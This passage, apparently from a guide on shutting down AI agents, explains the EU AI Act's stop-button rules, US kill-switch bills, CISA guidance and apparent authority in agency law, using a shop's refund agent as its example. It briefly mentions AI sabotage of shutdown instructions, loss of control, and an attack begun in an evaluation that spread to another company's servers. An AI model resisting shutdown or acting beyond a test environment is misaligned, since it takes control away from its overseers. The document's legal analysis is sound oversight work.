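Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is similar to approval fatigue. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

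These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, in force from 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a "safe state" is a useful standard for it too, because stopping halfway through a payment can leave it unclear whether the payment went through.

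The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require the largest AI providers to maintain a working way to stop their systems. It would initially apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

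The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so. The government would then verify the result. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

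The order fails closed because the stop stays in place if no one acts. Whether that is wise depends on what relies on the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model or switching to a backup.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, so a company could argue that a similar attack is excluded too. But the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that an incident counts as soon as its effects leave the test environment.

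Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but would let the companies decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and doctors' prescription software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

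A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses the ownership and identity of agents. Two House members announced it on 9 September but had not yet introduced it a week later. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. For an ordinary company, such guidelines would probably matter more than a kill switch at a model provider, because a forgotten agent can do harm even if its model works perfectly.

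Official advice is already available without a new law. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate on 1 May. The agencies ask organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. For example, the shop might use a simple rule to refund every parcel the courier reports as lost, which would leave fewer permissions to grant and review.

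### When outsiders haven't heard

Withdrawing an agent's authority inside the shop doesn't necessarily end the shop's obligations to others. Under the law of agency, an agent can bind a principal, the person or company it acts for. Apparent authority arises when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, explains that ending the agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

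Suppose helper A has booked parcel collections with a courier every day for six months, and the shop has paid every bill. The manager withdraws the helper's grant at noon but doesn't tell the courier. At 12:05 the helper, which is still running, books ten more collections by e-mail. The courier has no reason to doubt the booking, so the shop may have to pay for it. Legally, the revocation delay then lasts until the courier learns of the change, however quickly the shop updated its own systems.

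The doctrine of apparent authority was made for human agents, and the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent. This does little to protect a company that uses one, because companies are generally responsible for what they do with their tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision was based on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, and it doesn't bind other courts.

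A promise to a customer can cause the same problem as a booking. If the refund agent writes "we have approved your $80 refund" a minute before the stop, the gate can block the payment, but the customer may still have a claim to the money. The agent should therefore confirm a refund only after the provider has paid it.

The shop should keep a list of the outside companies that deal with its agents and notify each one when it withdraws a grant. It can also agree with the courier that bookings are valid only if the courier checks the helper's current status first. If the courier then skipped the check, it would have a much weaker case that it reasonably believed the helper still had authority.
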